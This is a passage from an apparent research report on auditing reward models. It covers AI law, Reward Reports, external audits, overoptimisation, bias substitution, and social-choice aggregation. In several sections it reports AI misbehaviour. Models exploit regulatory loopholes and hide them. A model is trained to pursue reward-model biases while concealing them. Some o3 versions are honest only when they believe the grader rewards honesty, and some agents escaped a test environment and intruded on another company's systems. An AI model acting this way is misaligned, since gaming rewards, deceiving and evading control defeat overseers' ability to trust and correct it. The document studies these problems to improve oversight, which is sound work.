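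Companion-chatbot laws are narrower. California's 2025 law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for messages about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has similar rules on suicide and requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. Both laws regulate how the product treats its users and let the developer choose the training reward.

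| Rule | What it examines | Does it reach the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | A system's likely effect on people | Only as evidence of why the system behaves as it does |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Data, tests and documentation | Yes, once the postponed duties apply |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Records kept for the authorities | Yes, as part of what the developer optimised |
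| EU code of practice | Risk of large-scale manipulation | Indirectly, through the risk assessment |
| FTC Act | Whether a practice misleads consumers | Only as evidence |
| US employment discrimination law | Decisions about applicants and employees | Only as evidence |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Notices and safety procedures | No |

Most of these rules would let a company keep a reward that favours flattery, provided the finished product stays within the law. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent the problem early. But because the law applies to what the product does, a company can't avoid it by replacing its reward model with a rubric or an AI judge.

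### Documenting a reward

Records connect a harmful product to the decision that caused it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard record for systems that learn from feedback. Existing documents, such as the model cards that developers publish with a new model, describe a system at one moment. A Reward Report is updated after release, because the developer retrains the system on users' responses to it.

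The report has six sections. The first identifies the organisation responsible and the dates on which the reward was in use. The second explains what the reward should achieve, and the third covers who is affected and how they can contest the system's decisions. The last three cover technical details, evaluation and maintenance. In the technical section, the developer explains, among other things, how it chose the scale of each term when the reward has several.

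Gilbert and colleagues also ask the developer for "oversight metrics", which it monitors but deliberately leaves out of the reward, and for its reasons for leaving them out. The maintenance section lists events that should reopen the report, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The section ends with a changelog of what the developer changed and why, which they consider the main difference from other documentation.

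Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. They wrote the report from public documents and with help from the chatbot's designers. In it, they raised questions that a model card would not normally answer, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. The paper offers worked examples like this one, but no evidence that companies that write such reports end up with better rewards.

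### An invented audit

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for customers who are behind on their loan payments. Customers complain that it sounds cold, so the developers add a reward model for supportiveness to their existing reward for accuracy. A year later, an auditor reviews the records.

| What the auditor examines | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A plan to reduce the number of customers who leave the chat upset, with no mention of their debts |
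| Data and raters | 20,000 comparisons by contractors, who could not see the customer's account |
| Weight | 20% for supportiveness and 80% for accuracy at launch |
| Tests | A pass on a test for false reassurance, run at those weights |
| Sign-off | Approval by the head of product, based on a one-page summary |
| Changes | An increase in the weight on supportiveness to 30% after four months, with no new test |
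| Remedy | A button for reporting answers, which sends reports to the team that adjusts the chatbot's tone |

The auditor then looks at one kind of answer, which tells customers that a missed payment won't affect their credit record. The claim is false. The supportiveness model scores it three points above the truth, because the raters had no means of checking it and liked how it sounded. The accuracy reward scores it one point below the truth. If supportiveness has weight w, the overall advantage of the false answer is

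3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

This is negative at the launch weight of 20% and positive at 30%. If the starting model gives the false answer 10% of the time, then at β = 5 the trained model gives it about 4% of the time under the launch weights and 23% under the new ones.

The two reward models did not change during the year, so an audit limited to their scores would have given the same result before and after the engineer raised the weight. The changelog shows when the trouble began, and that the engineer broke no rule, because the bank had never required a new test or signature for such a change. Responsibility therefore lies mainly with whoever designed the approval process, and the auditor can name that person.

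Restoring the old weight and retraining would protect future customers. The bank would also have to search its chat logs for people who received the false answer, correct it and compensate those who missed payments because of it. An oversight metric, most obviously the number of customers who miss their next payment after using the chatbot, could have exposed the problem months earlier, since it does not depend on how customers felt about the conversation.

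All this depends on the bank having kept honest records. A company can also document a bad reward perfectly, so the auditor still has to test the scores and the finished chatbot.

### What developers publish about their rewards

Companies publish much less information than a Reward Report would contain. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 and OpenAI's rubrics for two of its reward models are useful, but an outsider could not learn from them who approved a reward or what would make the company withdraw it.

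OpenAI has disclosed the most after something went wrong, as with GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins. Even then, it didn't say how much weight each reward had in GPT-4o's training, so outsiders can't do the kind of calculation in the bank example. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details secret, since developing a reward takes expensive data and much trial and error.

### What outside auditors need

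The main reason for using outside auditors is that the audited company may have an interest in the result, but how much they can find out depends on what the company lets them see. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

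Goyal and colleagues point out that auditors need data, in the form of queries to the model, and computing power to analyse the answers, as well as the access to the model that companies and auditors usually argue about. They measured how much each resource helped by training small networks, called probes, to carry out three audits. At the lowest level of access, the probes received only a model's final output. At higher levels, they also received the probabilities behind the output and then the model's internal layers, starting with those nearest the output.

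| Audit | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does a model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing |
| Did the developer pass on the model's real response? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early layers |
| Is a chatbot's reply a lie? | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the first layer, with modest gains from queries and computing |

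When the probe's training data did not include the kind of lie being tested, more computing helped, but more access did not always help. These results suggest that an auditor checking for unequal treatment can often make up for limited access by asking more questions, while one checking for deception is more likely to need access to the model's internals. The fairness result comes from small classifiers trained on artificial data, so it may not apply to a large chatbot. None of the three audits involved a reward model. The most useful access to a reward model might be quite modest, because an auditor who could submit answers and receive scores could run most of the paired tests that researchers use on open reward models.

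Auditors can also choose their questions better. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring how much better a model ranks texts about one group than texts about another. The auditor fits two stand-in models to the answers received so far, one that makes the gap between the groups as large as those answers allow and one that makes it as small as possible. The auditor then asks the real model about the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

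This method needed 144 queries to measure the gap to within 0.02 on a hate-speech detector with a planted bias, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling from each group. The saving was smaller on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's professions from their biographies (340 queries against 1,748). With an allowed error of 0.05 on that task, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling needed 212. Hartmann and colleagues had correct labels for every text, but an auditor looking for flattery or misleading advice would first have to pay people to label the answers, which could easily cost more than the queries.

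### How long an audit lasts

Even a good audit can be out of date the next day, because the company can change the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how quickly this matters by asking language models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran rounds in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 queries in all.

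By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first, and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. That preference appeared in all 16 test runs, including those on the replacement models, though its size varied. The direction of the bias reported in the 2025 audit was therefore still correct, but its reported size was not.

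Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission independent bias audits of the AI tools they use in hiring, and a result can serve as evidence for up to a year. Providers' notice periods for changes ranged from nothing to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not give the notice it had promised. An employer could therefore rely in good faith on an audit of a model that the provider has since changed.

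Facchini recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes, and recording with every response which version produced it. The same approach would suit rewards. The bank's audit no longer applied once the engineer raised the weight on supportiveness, and a fixed annual audit could have left the problem in place for eight more months. If changes are frequent, full audits would be expensive, so a company might repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect.

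### Keeping to the letter of the rules

A company could respond to all these rules by adding compliance to the reward, so that the model loses points whenever it breaks a rule. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, give reason to doubt that this would be enough. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes plans under written regulations and earns reward for the outcome. Thirty-two of them reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes.

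During reinforcement learning, the models found plans that obeyed the text of a rule but defeated its purpose, although nobody had told them to look for loopholes. In the 32 historical settings, these plans covered about 61% of the gaps that real authorities had later closed. Whenever a plan succeeded, the researchers added a new rule against it. In longer runs, the models often adapted to the wording of the new rule but kept the underlying trick, so their later plans looked more compliant than the earlier ones. With much heavier penalties, the models took longer to find their first loophole but found almost as many.

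Training was only part of the cause. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, those plans already covered about 54% of the historical gaps. In the invented settings, the trained model did no better than the best method without training. The model seems to have been able to find loopholes before training, and asking it for a high score was often enough to make it do so. A language model simulated and scored the consequences of every plan, so the experiment shows that a model can find loopholes but not how often this would happen in a real institution.

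The models usually refused when someone asked them directly for loopholes, but hardly ever refused when the same task was presented as maximising a score. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. A company that relied on refusals or the model's own assessment to check compliance would miss most of the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend having independent reviewers and experts in the relevant field audit outcomes.

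One rule requires companion chatbots to remind users every three hours to take a break. A developer might reward a chatbot for long conversations and penalise it for omitting this reminder. The chatbot could then learn to give the reminder on time but add that it was just about to say something important. A check that the reminder appeared would find full compliance, but an auditor who measured how many people took a break would find the fault, unless the developer had made that figure part of the reward too.

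## Does a clean audit predict how the trained model behaves?

A developer who finds no preference for flattery in a reward model hopes that the language model trained on it won't flatter either. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy argued for routine audits before training on roughly these grounds, although they warned that a language model doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model. Most of the law judges the finished product instead.

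Auditing the reward model and testing the trained model have each failed at least once. Developers could learn little about gender stereotypes from a reward model's high benchmark rank, and the reward for one ChatGPT personality led to mentions of goblins well beyond that personality. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before release, and most of the results looked good.

### The score rises while quality falls

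Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the basic problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of quality would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

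The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score roughly followed

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as invented values, and use the usual formula for the distance, log N − (N − 1)/N. The true gain is then 0.64 with four draws, peaks at 1 with about 150, and is back down to 0.75 with 22,000.

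Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally reached a higher peak. An audit that uses ordinary answers covers the beginning of the curve, where the small reward model's scores still largely match the gold model's. The experiment can't show where the peak would be for a current chatbot, because the models were small and the gold standard was itself a reward model.

### Removing one bias

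Gao and colleagues did not modify the reward models, but developers who find a bias usually try to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens when they do.

Suppose a reward model favours answers that are long, confident or accurate. The developer takes an audit distribution, meaning a fixed set of prompts and answers, and estimates how many points each extra word adds when the other features stay the same. The repair subtracts those points:

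repaired score = old score − points per word × number of words

If the developer repeats the test on the same answers, it will show no preference for length, because the repair was calculated to give that result. But training leads the language model to write different answers. The answers it writes once it has been optimised for the repaired score form the policy-induced distribution, in which length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently.

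*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the result by comparing a policy optimised for the old score with one optimised for the repaired score, both under the same optimisation pressure.

| True quality | No other unwanted habit changed | Another unwanted habit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

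A repair for length bias can overcorrect because it subtracts too much, which a weaker repair would fix. It can also overcorrect because length was partly useful, for example when a good explanation needs the space. In that case, a weaker repair only does less damage. Trying the repair at several strengths shows which problem it is.

The word "substitution" is a little misleading because the definition counts a change in either direction. A repair that lowered quality would get the same label whether it made the model more or less overconfident.

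### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical audit results by constructing a case of each. The version below reverses one of the proof's correlations so that the repair increases confidence.

Suppose each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, all measured in standard deviations from the average. True quality is accuracy alone. The score before the repair is length + confidence + accuracy, and the repair removes length, leaving confidence + accuracy. The three features are unrelated in the audit distribution.

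When the features follow a bell curve, ideal RLHF training moves the average of each feature by β times its covariance with the reward, calculated over the starting model's answers. Taking length out of the reward therefore has these effects:

change in accuracy = −β × Cov(accuracy, length)

change in confidence = −β × Cov(confidence, length)

The paper's β runs the other way, as Lambert's does, so its formulas divide by β where these multiply.

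The table applies the same repair to four starting models at β = 1.

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate (−0.5), equally confident (0) | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| less accurate (−0.5), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| more accurate (+0.25), less confident (−0.5) | −0.25 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
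| more accurate (+0.5), equally confident (0) | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the audited answers are identical in every row, so any score calculated from them, such as ranking accuracy or a win rate, must be identical too. Knowing the true quality of every audited answer wouldn't distinguish the rows, because those values are also the same in each. Adding more kinds of test question wouldn't distinguish them either, as long as the answers don't come from the optimised policy.

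Audits that count only which answer wins also miss the scale of the scores. Halving all of a reward model's scores leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Repairing a reward model usually changes the spread of its scores, so it can weaken or strengthen optimisation without changing the reward model's benchmark accuracy.

### How much the proof rules out

The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. Its four outcomes also come from varying the starting model, which a developer normally knows. If the audited answers come from that model and the developer knows β, an auditor can estimate both changes without training anything by weighting each answer by e^(β × reward), as in Shapira and colleagues' formula for agreement. This stops working when training favours answers the starting model hardly ever gives, because the sample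 will contain few or none of them.

The result is therefore most damaging for public benchmarks, which test every reward model on the same answers regardless of which language model it will train. Benchmark scores still have some predictive value. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and optimised a policy against each, using the other reward models in turn as the standard of quality. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the results was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

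That is useful for discarding a bad reward model but too weak to certify a good one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared four reward models, and the one with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy. The four policies differed by only 1.2 points on average, and each came from a single run, so this case alone proves little.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested whether substitution happens in ordinary training by using reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The reward was the score from the Skywork model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had audited, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. The four models trained at each setting differed only in their random seeds.

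| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

After training with the penalty, the model was less accurate and more confident on open questions, and its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, all these figures stayed close to the original model's, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

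The experiment is better evidence that the length penalty had a harmful side effect than that it shifted pressure from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy was earning more of its reward through confidence. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, and Fein and colleagues' work on hedged answers makes this plausible. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. With only four runs, the 95% interval for accuracy under the heaviest penalty was 29% to 52%.

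Sycophancy did not change significantly, though the original model already abandoned correct answers so often under pushback that a rise would have been hard to see. A penalty on length could still unintentionally favour replies that endorse the user. The same researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts.

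### Repairs that researchers have already published

The researchers also retested two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the best answer before and after the researchers applied a method.

A method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all answers pooled together, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Of the five repaired reward models, two chose worse answers than before, two chose better ones, and one changed too little to tell whether its choices were better or worse. Most of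 these differences were small.

The other method, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the network. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this was partly a test of their own work. Four of the five reward models chose better answers after the repair. The Allen Institute's model did not, and its new choices won only 46% of comparisons with its old ones. A developer could not have predicted these poorer choices on general questions from the model's earlier gains on mathematics or its steady benchmark accuracy.

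*Reward Bias Substitution* then surveys 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or in training on preferences. In five of them, including the two methods just described, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 tested optimised policies and reported better quality, but did not track a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 left the outcome open. None reported enough evidence to certify success. This doesn't mean that most of the repairs failed, since few of their designers had reason to measure other biases, such as confidence after a repair for length.

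### Testing an optimised policy

The same paper proves that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring both true quality and the other unwanted habits in policies optimised before and after the repair. The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by those two measurements, but the measurements themselves are hard to make.

Developers need to measure true quality by a standard independent of the reward, or an overconfident policy may look like an improvement. They also have to choose which habits to track, and they can miss a substitution if the new habit isn't on their list. A developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can report no substitution among those three, even though the policy may have started inventing quotations.

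*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting models from different families. It also recommends that developers publish the change in each tracked habit, the change in quality, and the spread of the scores before and after the repair. An audit of the reward model can't certify how the trained model will behave, but it remains useful because a search for unknown biases, like the one by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, can identify more habits to track.

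### Four teams and a model with a hidden objective

If developers have to test the optimised policy anyway, they might not need to examine the reward model too. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this idea quite directly in an exercise at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial news articles, research papers and memos that described these biases as real. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for exploiting 47 of the biases and for not revealing that it was doing so.

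The model also exploited the other five biases, although the reward in that training neither favoured nor penalised them. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model also exploited new biases described in a prompt. A version trained without the invented documents did this much less often. An audit of the training reward could have correctly found no preference for self-referential poems, and the trained model would still have written them.

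Four teams who knew none of this then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internals and training data | A feature inside the network | 1.5 |
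| 2 | The model's internals and training data | Odd behaviour, then a feature inside the network | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model read about worrying AI behaviour or behaved oddly. The training texts that activated those features included some of the invented documents. Team 3 began the model's replies with a fake private note about what it should not mention, and the model sometimes completed the note with remarks about reward models.

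Team 4 noticed many strange habits but identified fewer than 15% of them. It could not rule out that the developers had trained each habit directly. The model would have described all 52 biases if asked about the invented Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, but Team 4 had no reason to ask about it.

In practice, Team 3 used only the model's replies and the training data, so the data seem to have mattered more than access to the network. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by meaning, using the sentence that had led Team 1 to its answer, would have turned up the documents too.

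The exercise was unrealistic in ways that favoured the successful teams. The cause was written in plain English in the data, whereas a real reward model's biases are usually spread across thousands of comparisons. But real models don't usually receive special training to hide their objectives. The four teams also differed in size and experience, so their hours are only a rough guide to which method works best. Still, Team 4's failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that examining behaviour is enough. The teams did not have the reward model, and a list of its biases would have shown Team 4 that chocolate in recipes and missing medical advice had a common cause.

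### Models that act on what they think a grader rewards

Marks and colleagues deliberately taught their model to pursue whatever it believed reward models liked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied the same tendency in models that had learned it through ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper calls this tendency reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program or a person.

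In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray technical data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Ordinary tests rarely reveal whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the intended goal. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader wants something else is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test.

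Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

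grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership instead would have a negative gap. A model that used comprehensions more often only because it had read about them would do so in both copies, leaving the gap near zero.

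The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. In another, it would suffer bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both tests, the early version behaved similarly whatever it believed about the grader. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

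To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. They also trained three models, each to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

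The o3 versions were not finished products, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect safety training would remove. It also can't easily show this for a model that disbelieves the documents. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later discussion of the same work, accepts that any behavioural test of this kind depends on giving the model false beliefs. It suggests an alternative that takes fewer resources, inserting the belief into the model's written reasoning, but this could miss reasoning the model doesn't write down.

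Related signs appear in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is weaker evidence than the o3 results because a model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness.

Reward-seeking is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge only the trained model. A model may score well on an honesty test because it is honest, or because it predicts that the test will reward honesty. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may behave differently in its audits when it recognises that it is being evaluated. Training the model on its failures may not help, because it could learn more about what graders reward instead. Reward-seeking is also a problem for anyone who wants to certify the reward model, because even a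 reward that always favoured honesty could produce a model that is honest only when it predicts that it will be graded.

### Which checks to combine

The evidence favours checking the reward model, a briefly optimised policy and the finished model, because each check can reveal problems that the others miss.

Auditing should start with the reward model, while it is still easy to change. The most informative answers to score come from the developer's own starting model, given prompts like those users will send. The developer can use these scores to estimate how the planned amount of optimization pressure will change flattery or false reassurance. An automated search can also find biases that nobody had thought to check for.

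The developer should then optimise against the reward and look at the answers. Best-of-N sampling needs no training, so a developer who can run only one check might reasonably choose it. But it leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show a habit spreading from one set of instructions to another, as happened with the goblins, or a model learning to pursue the grader's approval. Detecting either requires at least a short run of reinforcement learning.

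Auditors of the finished model should have its training data and the list of biases from the earlier checks. They should also vary what the model believes about its grader, especially in tests of honesty. A good result on those tests would be more convincing if the model's behaviour changed little when those beliefs changed.

No published experiment has measured how well all these checks predict deception. Zang and colleagues compared audit results with training results but did not include deception, and Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions about agreement only under best-of-N sampling.

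A suitable experiment would start with about 20 reward models, some of them repaired, that differ in how strongly they favour misleading answers. Auditors would score each one on a public benchmark, on the starting language models' own answers and by best-of-N sampling, and record their predictions. The researchers would then train three different language models against each reward model, and people given the relevant facts would judge how often the 60 resulting models gave misleading answers. This should be affordable with small models, since each experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* needed at most one rented graphics processor.

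If the scores on the starting models' own answers predicted deception almost as well as best-of-N sampling did, developers could rely on those scores for most decisions. The researchers should also measure the grader gap of every trained model. If the predictions failed mainly for models with a large gap, better audits of the reward would not fix the problem, because those models would be responding to their beliefs about the grader as well as to the reward.

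## Whose norms should a reward model be checked against?

Before an auditor can say a reward model favours misleading answers, somebody has to decide which answers are misleading. The reward model's training data can't settle this. The usual test measures how well the reward model predicts raters' choices in comparisons held out from training. If raters chose flattery 73% of the time, a reward model that gives flattery a 73% chance of winning gets the best possible score, and one that favours frank advice scores worse.

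Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point to a similar mistake in healthcare, where using medical spending as a stand-in for medical need led to racial disparities in who received help. More accurate predictions of spending would not have fixed this, because spending was the wrong thing to predict. An auditor who suspects that raters rewarded the wrong thing likewise needs a standard independent of the raters' choices. The main candidates are majority preference, expert judgement, the developer's written specification, the law and public deliberation.

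### Five possible standards

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for listening to a rater. The rater may stand in for the developer, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as a representative of the public. Which reason applies depends on the question, and so does which of the five standards applies.

Majority preference works best when the question is what people think. Whether a word is offensive depends largely on community standards, so Coyne would ask a representative group and record how their opinions vary. But a majority can be wrong about facts, and it can outvote a few people who have much more at stake. Some votes may also not reflect real preferences; *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is often true of raters' responses.

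Experts are the obvious choice for judging facts. A pharmacist can tell whether an answer gives the wrong dose, no matter how many people found it convincing, but has no special authority on how bluntly a chatbot should speak to a frightened patient. Coyne rules out treating anyone's judgement as evidence of the right answer when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent fact or social standard settles the matter.

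A developer's specification has the advantage of existing before the audit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's specification as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach, and leaves responsibility with the company. The weakness is that the company writes the standard it is judged by, and may write it vaguely. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and acknowledges that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Two careful auditors could use such a document and reach different verdicts on the same answer.

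Developers' preferences can shape the data even without a written specification. Coyne quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants for rating jobs who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Comparing InstructGPT's reward model with its raters' judgments would therefore have largely tested whether it matched the developers' preferences.

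The law has an authority that no company document has, and courts can enforce it. But it mostly sets a minimum standard, which permits nearly all everyday flattery, and it differs between jurisdictions.

Public deliberation suits choices that no expert can settle, such as whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question. Coyne recommends giving a representative group binding authority over such choices. The organiser still chooses the participants, the questions and what happens to the answers. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company says that experts or the public decided while it keeps much of the control itself.

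An auditor can use several of these at once. For a bank's chatbot, the auditor can ask experts whether a missed payment affects a credit record, consult the law on what the bank owes customers it misled, and check the bank's own specification for how gently to break the news.

### How one score combines people who disagree

Ordinary reward model training ranks answers by their *Borda count* rather than by majority preference. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the alternatives, and adding the shares gives the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled comparisons produces this ranking.

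Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a mediocre poem, and the draft replies are warm praise (A), tactful criticism (B) and blunt criticism (C). From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: tactful criticism | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
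| C: blunt criticism | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Tactful criticism (B) has the highest total, although only 40% of raters prefer it to praise (A). A reward model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.31 points above A, and C about 1.24 points below A. It therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose tactful criticism over praise, rather than the actual 40%. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, ideal training at β = 3 raises the share of tactful criticism to 71%.

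This happens because each answer gets a single score, which is used in all its contests. B's unanimous win over C raises the score B carries into its other contests too. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. This happens to help honesty here, but it would have helped flattery if flattery had been the compromise.

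The result also depends on which drafts the developer includes. Without the blunt criticism, which nobody ranks first, praise wins by 60% to 40%. If the developer keeps the criticism and adds a second version of the praise that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the original praise also wins, by 2.2 to 1.8. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies. Giving less weight to groups of similar answers can correct for this, but the developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

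Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks answers by how many contests they win. This apparent data-cleaning step therefore changes the model's top answer to praise, which beats both alternatives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 60% who like praise pretended to prefer blunt criticism to tactful criticism, the totals would be 1.2 for praise, 1.0 for blunt criticism and 0.8 for tactful criticism.

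The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly drawn pairs and a separate score for every answer. Real networks use the same parameters to score all answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple reward model gives the lower score to the answer that every rater prefers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes such reversals rarer. The number of raters per pair may also matter, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow the majority when a single rater labels each comparison.

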